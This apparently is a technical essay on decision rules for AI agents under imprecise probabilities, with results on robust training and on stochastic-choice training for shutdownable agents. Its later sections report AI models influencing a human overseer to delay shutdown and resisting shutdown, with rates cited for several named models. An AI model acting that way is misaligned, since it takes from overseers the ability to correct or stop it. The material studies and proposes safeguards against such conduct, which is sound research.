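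Developers can also check calibration, meaning whether events happen about as often as the forecasts imply. *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (2026) calls a series of ranges calibrated if the number of events lies between the sum of the lower probabilities and the sum of the upper ones. If an agent gives each of 100 machines a fault probability of 0.6 to 0.8, between 60 and 80 of them should have the fault. A range of 0 to 1 for every machine always passes. Errors can also cancel out, since the agent would pass if all of the first 50 machines and only 20 of the rest had the fault. Developers should therefore check separate groups of machines too.

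Calibration may also conflict with a good score. Fröhlich and Williamson (2024), in *Scoring Rules and Calibration for Imprecise Probabilities*, define both for a particular decision problem and find that the two goals always agree for single probabilities but not necessarily for sets. Manchingal's evaluation metric involves a different trade-off, between accuracy and precision. It adds a prediction's distance from the truth to a penalty for the size of its credal set. The developer chooses the penalty's weight, and that choice can change which model ranks best. For a deferring agent, the losses from asking and from mistakes are a better basis for that weight than a general preference for precision.

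## Training an agent to follow each rule

An agent with a learned credal set still needs to follow a decision rule. A developer can write the rule into the program, which then calculates expectations over the set whenever the agent has to choose. Alternatively, the developer can train a policy (a function from what the agent observes to what it does) until its behaviour matches the rule without explicit calculation.

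A developer can write any of the four rules into the program, and an inspector can check the calculation. But the program needs a list of options and their utilities, which an agent partway through a long task rarely has. A trained policy doesn't need the list, but it may follow the rule on its training cases and break it elsewhere.

Reinforcement learning also suits some rules better than others, because it adjusts a policy to increase a single number, the reward. Gamma-maximin fits this method because it gives each option a single score. Maximality and E-admissibility return sets of options, and a reward for the agent's final choice does not encode that several options are permitted.

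### Worst-case training for Gamma-maximin

To train an agent to follow Gamma-maximin, a developer looks for the policy π that maximises

min over P in M of E(π, P),

where M is the credal set and E(π, P) is the expected reward of the policy under distribution P. This is called distributionally robust optimisation. A common version divides the training data into groups and treats the distribution in each group as an extreme point of the credal set. The algorithm measures the average reward in each group, gives more weight to the groups where it is lowest, updates the policy to increase the weighted average, and repeats. *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* (2026) brings this approach to language models.

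Suppose the maintenance agent trains on records from two factories. Fault E causes 25% of stops in the first and 75% in the second, and the agent cannot tell which factory a machine is in. If the policy favours repair A, it does badly in the first factory, so the algorithm gives that factory more weight and pushes the policy towards repair B. Favouring B has the opposite effect. The two effects balance when the policy picks each repair half the time, which gives an expected value of 0.5 in both factories.

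Trained policies usually assign a probability to each action, so robust training finds the best mixture, which here is a coin toss between the two repairs. If deferring is worth 0.4, the trained agent therefore never defers, although Gamma-maximin requires deferral when the agent can't randomise. A developer who doesn't want the agent to guess has to restrict training to deterministic policies or correct the value of deferring. The policy may also keep swinging between the two repairs during training instead of settling at even odds.

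For tasks with many steps, the equivalent is a robust Markov decision process, in which the probabilities of moving between states can vary within limits. The agent values a state s by

V(s) = max over a of min over P of [r(s, a) + γ × Σ P(s′) × V(s′)],

where r is the immediate reward, γ discounts later rewards, and P ranges over the transition probabilities allowed for that state and action. The algorithm repeats this calculation until the values stop changing.

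Suppose a machine earns 1 per hour and has a 10% to 30% chance of breaking down permanently each hour. The agent can hand it to an engineer at any time for a value of 4. Without discounting, running the machine is worth 1 divided by the breakdown probability, or about 3.3 in the worst case, so the robust agent hands it over immediately. An agent that used the middle value of 20% would value running the machine at 5 and keep it running. The method normally sets the limits separately for each state, which makes the credal set rectangular and can discard useful knowledge, as in the sensor problem.

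The main weakness of worst-case training is that its results depend on which distributions the developer includes. The agent gets no protection against a factory unlike any in the records. A group with many mislabelled records can also dominate training, because the policy keeps doing badly on it whatever it learns.

### The infra-Bayesian experiments

Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, built a small agent based on infra-Bayesianism, the theory that combines Gamma-maximin with a special update. The agent learns about its environment from rewards, but its decision rule is programmed in. It calculates the lower expectation of each candidate policy and selects the policy with the highest one. The experiments therefore test the rule applied at decision time, not whether training can instil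 it.

Most of the tests use two-armed bandits, in which an agent repeatedly chooses between two arms that give rewards with unknown probabilities. As a check, Aryal and colleagues first gave the agent a single distribution in four ordinary bandits. Its results exactly matched those of a standard Bayesian agent.

In another bandit, the payout probabilities could change every round, between 0.3 and 0.7 for the first arm and between 0.4 and 0.8 for the second. The infra-Bayesian agent always pulled the second arm, which guarantees an average of at least 0.4. At worst, this loses 0.3 per round compared with the better arm, while always pulling the first arm could lose 0.5. The Bayesian agents were each certain of one extreme combination of probabilities, so some pulled the first arm. They are a weak baseline, and Aryal and colleagues acknowledge that a Bayesian agent with a uniform prior would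 also have chosen the second arm.

The most informative test adds a trap to a choice between two arms. One arm gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, and the agent doesn't know which is which. In a safe world, that is all the agent has to learn. In a risky world, the arm with the 0.7 probability also has a small chance of giving a catastrophic reward of −1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent did not assign a probability to the world being risky, while the Bayesian agents started with an estimate. Regret is the expected reward an agent loses compared with the best policy for someone who knows the true world.

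| Share of worlds that are risky | Agent | Catastrophe rate | Median regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, expecting 99% | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, expecting 1% | 65% | 609.6 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 0% | 39.6 |
| 1% | Bayesian, expecting 1% | 1.5% | 0.4 |

The infra-Bayesian agent did as well as a Bayesian agent with the right estimate, and far better than one with a badly wrong estimate. Another type of Bayesian agent, which explores by acting on randomly drawn hypotheses, had a catastrophe rate of 64.5% when its estimate was equally wrong.

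The advantage depends on how extreme the error was. The results imply that each pull of the trapped arm loses 9.6 on average, while avoiding the better arm in a safe world loses 0.4. A Bayesian agent that knows which arm has the higher reward should therefore avoid that arm if the probability of a risky world is above 0.4 / (9.6 + 0.4), or 4%. An initial estimate of 5% would have made the agent cautious.

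Caution also led to high regret when most worlds were safe. The infra-Bayesian agent's regret of 39.6 corresponds to 99 pulls of the worse arm. It almost never used the better arm, so it gathered little of the evidence that could have shown that arm was safe.

Aryal and colleagues also tested Newcomb's problem, in which the payoff depends on a prediction of the agent's own policy. The agent consistently found the best policy, but it knew the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy in advance, so it had nothing to learn. None of the experiments includes a state that carries over from one round to the next, so they provide little evidence about an agent that has to decide when to defer during a longer task.

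### Training bounds for interval dominance

A developer can implement interval dominance without a special reward. The developer trains a model to output a lower and an upper expected utility for each option, then adds a short program that removes every option whose upper value is below another option's lower value. The language model with five adapters described earlier works similarly, and its results are the main evidence for this approach.

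The bounds have to describe expected utility, not outcomes. Suppose a repair is known to work exactly half the time, with utility 1 if it works and 0 if it fails. Its expected utility is 0.5, but a network that predicts the 5th and 95th percentiles of the outcome will give a range of 0 to 1. An agent that used these ranges would rarely rule out an action, however much it knew.

If the reward for the agent's final choice also trained the bounds, the network would learn to inflate the lower bound of any option that had earned a high reward, because raising that bound can eliminate the option's rivals. The bounds would then no longer reflect the evidence. Developers can avoid this by training the bounds separately and keeping them fixed while training anything else. This would not stop the agent from keeping needlessly poor options, such as the worn part.

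### Learning which options to keep

An agent can learn to follow maximality or E-admissibility from examples of which options a person keeps and rejects. *Decision-making with E-admissibility given a finite assessment of choices* shows how to do this with a finite list of rejections.

Suppose an engineer rejects a contractor worth a fixed 0.6 when both repairs are available. Under E-admissibility, at least one repair must be worth more than 0.6 under every distribution she considers possible, so p, the probability of the fault, is above 0.6 or below 0.4. She also rejects waiting, worth 0.3, when the only alternative is repair A, so p is above 0.3. Together, these choices limit p to values between 0.3 and 0.4 or above 0.6. The credal set has a gap because we can't tell from her first choice which repair she thought was better than the contractor.

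The agent can now apply this set to a new menu in which deferring is worth 0.55. At each remaining value of p, at least one of the repairs is better than deferring, so the agent rules out deferral and permits both repairs. Maximality would also permit deferral, because neither repair is better than deferring at all of these values.

The algorithm treats each rejection as having several possible reasons, one for each option the person kept. It then tries every combination of reasons, using a linear program to check whether any distribution fits. Ten rejections with three possible reasons each could require 3¹⁰ = 59,049 linear programs for every option the agent tests. If the person kept only one option each time, one program is enough. The method can detect that a person's choices are inconsistent with E-admissibility, but a single careless rejection may leave no distribution that fits.

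Benavoli and colleagues, in their paper on the off-switch problem as a signalling game, describe a method that can tolerate such mistakes. It learns several utility functions from a person's choices and estimates how uncertain each function is. To imitate maximality, it rules out an option if another is better on every function. To imitate E-admissibility, it keeps the options that are best on at least one. The model can also include random errors, so that the probability of choosing option z over option y is

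Φ((ν(z) − ν(y)) / σ),

where ν is the utility function, σ measures how hard it is for the person to tell options apart, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Equal options give a probability of 50%, and a difference of σ gives about 84%.

However, a few learned functions can miss a compromise that is best only under a function between them, like option 3 in the biased-coin problem. The learned functions also don't separate beliefs from values. A person who keeps two options may be unsure which fault is present, or may know the fault and be torn between cost and speed. More evidence would help only in the first case.

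A developer who already has a credal set can calculate choice sets with linear programming and train a network to reproduce them, without asking anyone for examples. For E-admissibility, the network needs the whole menu as input, not just pairs of options. The trained network would make decisions faster, but it could still make mistakes on menus unlike those in training.

### Scoring sets of answers

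A classifier can also return a set of labels when it is unsure. *Skeptical binary inferences in multi-label problems with sets of probabilities* (Carranza Alarcón and Destercke, 2022) applies maximality and E-admissibility to problems where each answer is a list of yes-or-no labels. Ten labels give 1,024 possible answers and more than 500,000 pairs to compare. When the loss is the number of wrong labels, the paper's procedure finds the maximal answers in time nearly proportional to the number of possible answers.

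A faster method treats each label separately. It answers "yes" if the label's lower probability is above one half, "no" if its upper probability is below one half, and otherwise abstains. This can keep too many answers in general, but it is exact if the credal set comes from separate models for each label and the labels are independent. In that case, maximality and E-admissibility agree. In tests on real data, Carranza Alarcón and Destercke found that their method was cautious on difficult cases where the single-distribution version failed. It also handled reduced training data better than two standard ways of abstaining.

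One of their examples needs a correction. With four distributions over four answers, they find that E-admissibility excludes one answer that maximality permits. But an even mixture of two of these distributions gives every answer a probability of 0.25. They assume that the credal set is convex, so it contains this mixture. The excluded answer ties for best under the mixture, so E-admissibility permits it.

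Training a classifier to return sets of labels requires a way to score those sets. Discounted accuracy gives a set of n labels 1/n if it contains the right one and 0 otherwise. A correct set of two labels therefore scores 0.5, which is also the average score for guessing between them, so returning both has no advantage. In 2012, Marco Zaffalon, Giorgio Corani and Denis Mauá proposed utility-discounted accuracy, which rewards a classifier for expressing uncertainty. In one version, a correct set of n labels scores 1.6/n − 0.6/n², so a correct set of two scores 0.65.

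Suppose the probabilities of three faults are 0.45, 0.35 and 0.20:

| Answer | Probability that it includes the fault | Score if it does | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most probable fault | 0.45 | 1 | 0.45 |
| Two most probable faults | 0.80 | 0.65 | 0.52 |
| All three faults | 1 | 0.47 | 0.47 |

When only two faults are possible, returning both is better than guessing one if the more probable fault has a probability below 0.65. For an agent that defers, 0.65 could represent the value of giving an engineer a shortlist of two and letting her decide.

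This score can train an agent to return sets, but not to follow maximality or E-admissibility. It is calculated from a single distribution, and under it even an agent that is certain a fault has a probability of exactly 0.6 should return both answers. If p can be anywhere from 0.55 to 0.60, both rules permit only repair A, but the pair scores higher. If p can be anywhere from 0.45 to 0.95, both rules permit both repairs, but an agent trained where the actual rate is 0.9 would learn to return only repair A. The score also ranks every shortlist, so an agent that maximises it has complete preferences over shortlists.

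### Rewarding stochastic choice

Elliott Thornley has proposed training agents to lack certain preferences, as a safeguard against AI systems that resist shutdown. A trajectory is one possible course of events from an agent's start to its shutdown. The agent would have preferences between many trajectories of the same length but none between trajectories of different lengths. Thornley's definition is that an agent prefers one option to another if it always chooses it, and lacks a preference between them if it chooses stochastically.

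Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024), in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, tested the idea in gridworlds, which are small grids where an agent moves from cell to cell and collects coins. Pressing a button delays the agent's shutdown. The agent plays the same grid many times but cannot remember its earlier runs. In run i, its reward for collecting a coin of value c is

λ^(N − (i − 1)/k) × (c / m),

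where λ is a constant between 0 and 1, N is the number of earlier runs with the same length as this one, k is the number of available lengths, and m is the most that the agent could collect at the length it chose.

Suppose λ is 0.9, there are two trajectory lengths, and the agent chose the long one in each of its first four runs. In the fifth run, collecting everything on another long trajectory earns 0.9² = 0.81, and doing so on a short one earns 0.9⁻² ≈ 1.23. The agent would do best by alternating, but it can't remember its previous choice. Thornley and colleagues prove that the best policy is to choose each length with equal probability and then collect as much as possible.

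Neutrality is how evenly the agent chooses between lengths, on a scale from 0 to 1 when there are two. Usefulness is the share of the available coins it collects, given the length it chose. In the main gridworld, ten agents trained this way averaged 0.99 for neutrality and 0.90 for usefulness, while agents with an ordinary reward averaged 0.20 and 0.94. Neutrality also stayed above 0.5 despite large differences between the lengths, with one coin fixed at 1, the other set anywhere from 0.1 to 10, and no correction for m.

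Each of these agents learned only one gridworld. In *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) used two standard algorithms, PPO and A2C, to train neural networks on 976 gridworlds, and tested them on 200 new ones. They also trained Llama-3.2-3B, a small language model, on written versions of the choice. A later version, posted on the forum LessWrong under the same title, uses larger models and more varied tasks. In the table, the first figure in each pair is for the ordinary reward, except for the two 8B models, where it is for the model before this training.

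| Agent, tested on new cases | Usefulness | Neutrality |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 0.67 → 0.74 | 0.00 → 0.75 |
| A2C | 0.64 → 0.74 | 0.00 → 0.77 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 1.00 → 1.00 | 0.00 → 0.97 |
| Qwen3-8B | 1.00 → 1.00 | 0.01 → 1.00 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.94 → 1.00 | 0.71 → 1.00 |

The gridworld agents became more useful, which Cullen and colleagues did not expect. The agents with the ordinary reward did better on the training grids but worse on the new ones, so randomising may have reduced overfitting.

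Thornley and colleagues argue that an agent that randomises between a long and a short life would not also randomise about resisting shutdown. It would choose not to resist, because resisting usually takes effort or resources. Someone who is happy to let a coin decide between two options has no reason to spend effort or resources on biasing the coin. Similarly, an agent that lacks a preference between lengths of life should not spend them on making one length more likely.

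Cullen and colleagues gave Llama-3.2-3B a choice between influencing a human overseer to delay shutdown and leaving the overseer alone. Training reduced the rate of influence from 91% to 47%. This drop is weak evidence for the argument, because an agent that had learned to pick at random would influence the overseer about half the time.

The later tests distinguish these explanations better. In each, the agent can interfere to make a longer trajectory more likely, but doing so lowers the expected score at each length even though it raises the expected score overall. For example, suppose short and long trajectories are equally likely and score 2 and 10, for an average of 6. Interfering would make the long one 90% likely but reduce the scores to 1 and 9, for an average of 8.2. An agent that ignores its effect on the length should not interfere.

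Training reduced the average probability of interfering from 0.62 to 0.30 for Qwen3-8B and from 0.42 to 0.23 for Llama-3.1-8B. Both final figures are well below one half, so the models had learned to do more than randomise. Interfering was the most likely choice in at most 1% of cases after training, compared with more than half before. But if Qwen3-8B samples its actions from these probabilities, it still interferes almost a third of the time. Llama-3.1-8B also became reluctant to influence shutdown even when doing so improved the score at every length, which suggests that it had partly learned to avoid anything related to shutdown timing.

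In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) objects that solutions of this kind greatly reduce performance. The usefulness measure may not reflect this loss, because it compares what an agent collects only with the most it could have collected at the trajectory length it chose. In the main gridworld, the best coin is worth 3 on the long trajectory and 2 on the short one. An agent that chooses each length half the time collects 2.5 on average before discounting, about 17% less than one that always takes the long trajectory, yet both can get the maximum usefulness score. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that their measure differs from usefulness in the everyday sense, but cite Thornley's argument that neutral agents can still be useful in that sense because they would behave much like agents that are certain they can't affect when they will be shut down. They plan to test this claim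 in later experiments.

Thorstad also doubts that current evidence of shutdown resistance justifies such a sacrifice. In the experiment by Schlatter and colleagues, telling models to allow shutdown reduced resistance to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for OpenAI's o3, though only to 72% for Grok 4. Thorstad adds that researchers at Google DeepMind eliminated the behaviour in three leading models by explaining more clearly how to comply.

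### Two ways to lack a preference

With a credal set, an agent lacks a preference because it doesn't know enough. If the maintenance agent learns that the fault has a probability of 0.7, it can compare repair A with deferring at 0.5. Thornley's agents lack a preference between a short and a long trajectory even when they know exactly what will happen in each, so more evidence wouldn't give them one.

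When p could be anywhere between 0.25 and 0.75, the agent cannot compare repair A with deferring if deferring is worth 0.5, but it will defer if deferring becomes worth 0.8. Under Thornley's proposal, by contrast, the agent will not come to prefer the short trajectory to the long one no matter how much the short one improves.

Credal sets also don't determine how an agent picks among permitted options. An agent that follows maximality could always choose the first option on a list, but by Thornley's definition it would then have a preference. He and his colleagues use a different condition, also called maximality, that requires the agent to choose stochastically among the remaining options. The usual maximality rule doesn't require this.

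The connection is closer when the length is uncertain. If an agent cannot affect when it will be shut down and treats every probability distribution over lengths as possible, maximality rules out a plan when another is better at every length. A neutral agent reasons the same way about interference that would lower its utility. Thornley's full proposal also adds up the expected utilities at each length, which gives a complete ranking of plans that could end after the same set of lengths. Among those plans, the agent behaves as if it had one fixed distribution over lengths.

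This training would therefore not teach the maintenance agent when to consult an engineer. Consulting her and carrying out a repair could take the same time, in which case the agent would have ordinary preferences between them. The training might make the agent less likely to resist if she decided to switch it off.

### Does ordinary reward produce complete preferences?

Ordinary reward training usually makes agents more decisive. If an agent can observe everything relevant about its situation, at least one of its best policies is deterministic. In the gridworld tests by Cullen and colleagues, agents trained with the ordinary reward chose one length almost every time. This doesn't prove that their preferences were complete in the usual sense, because an agent that cannot compare two options can still choose consistently by habit.

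There is a stronger reason to expect completeness. Suppose 60% of machines with a certain symptom have fault E, and deferring is worth 0.5. Repair A earns more on average than deferring, so training reinforces it, even if the first few machines gave the agent too little evidence to prefer it. This is harmless after thousands of machines, because the evidence then supports the repair. But the agent may be just as decisive on rare machines without good reason, because it has received almost no reward signal there and its policy depends on what it learned from common ones.

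An agent can have complete preferences without having a single probability, however. Worst-case training also pushes an agent towards a complete ranking, but one that orders options by their lower expectation. Ordinary training can leave some randomness in an agent's choices. Before Thornley's method changed its behaviour, Llama-3.1-8B chose the longer trajectory with an average probability of 0.79. This randomness could reflect noise or a real inability to compare the trajectories.

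### Testing which rule an agent follows

A developer can test an agent by offering it choices on which the rules disagree. The test works better if every option ends in either a repaired machine or a broken one. Sure payments are unsuitable because a risk-averse agent may prefer a sure 0.4 to a gamble even if it assigns the gamble a single probability. Deferring could instead mean calling an engineer known to succeed 40% of the time. The table assumes that the agent believes p is between 0.25 and 0.75, can't randomise, and has no other reason to defer. A winning ticket guarantees a repaired machine, and refusing the ticket gives a known 40% chance of one.

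| Choice | Single probability | Gamma-maximin | E-admissibility | Maximality | Interval dominance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either repair, or the engineer | Never defers | Always defers | Never defers | May defer | May defer |
| Repair A with a new part or a slightly worse one | New part | New part | New part | New part | Either part |
| A ticket that wins if the fault is present, and separately one that wins if it is absent | Accepts at least one | Refuses both | May accept or refuse each | May accept or refuse each | May accept or refuse each |

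The first test is useful because the developer doesn't need to know the agent's credal set to interpret a deferral. Whatever p is, one of the repairs has at least a 50% chance of success, so an agent that calls the engineer is not following expected utility or E-admissibility.

An agent's choices can more easily rule out a rule than confirm it. Every Gamma-maximin choice is also maximal, so an agent that always defers in the first test might be following either Gamma-maximin or maximality with a habit of deferring. If it sometimes defers and sometimes chooses a repair, only maximality and interval dominance remain. The test with the two parts can then reveal interval dominance, but only if the agent sometimes takes the worse part. An agent with a single probability always makes E-admissible choices. To distinguish an agent following E-admissibility from one with a single probability, the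 developer would need to see the agent refuse both tickets or make some other combination of choices that no single distribution supports.

With a coin toss added to the first menu as a control, all four rules forbid calling an engineer who succeeds only 40% of the time. If the agent still calls her, it may be using deferral as a fallback, or it may have learned to ask for a reason not included in the stated odds.

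A language model's choices may seem random because they vary with the order or wording of the options, so Cullen and colleagues shuffled the order. *Towards shutdownable agents* uses the probability that the model assigns to each option, which avoids errors from small samples but doesn't explain where the randomness comes from.

Improving one option in small steps, like adding a cent to the toothpaste bet, helps to show why an agent chooses stochastically. If the agent has a complete ranking with some noise, as in the formula from Benavoli and colleagues, each improvement should make it more likely to choose that option. If it cannot compare the options, small improvements should change little. Thornley and colleagues use a similar test to argue that their reward produces incomplete preferences. Their agents always chose a long trajectory with a coin worth 2 over a long trajectory with a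 coin worth 1, but chose stochastically between either of these and a short trajectory with a coin worth 1. However, these results came from separate agents in separate gridworlds, so they don't show that any one agent had all three attitudes.

If improvements have no effect, the developer can tell the agent the actual probability of the fault. An agent that was undecided because of its credal set should now choose the better option. If it still chooses at random, its indecision comes from its values or training, and more data about the machine will not resolve it.
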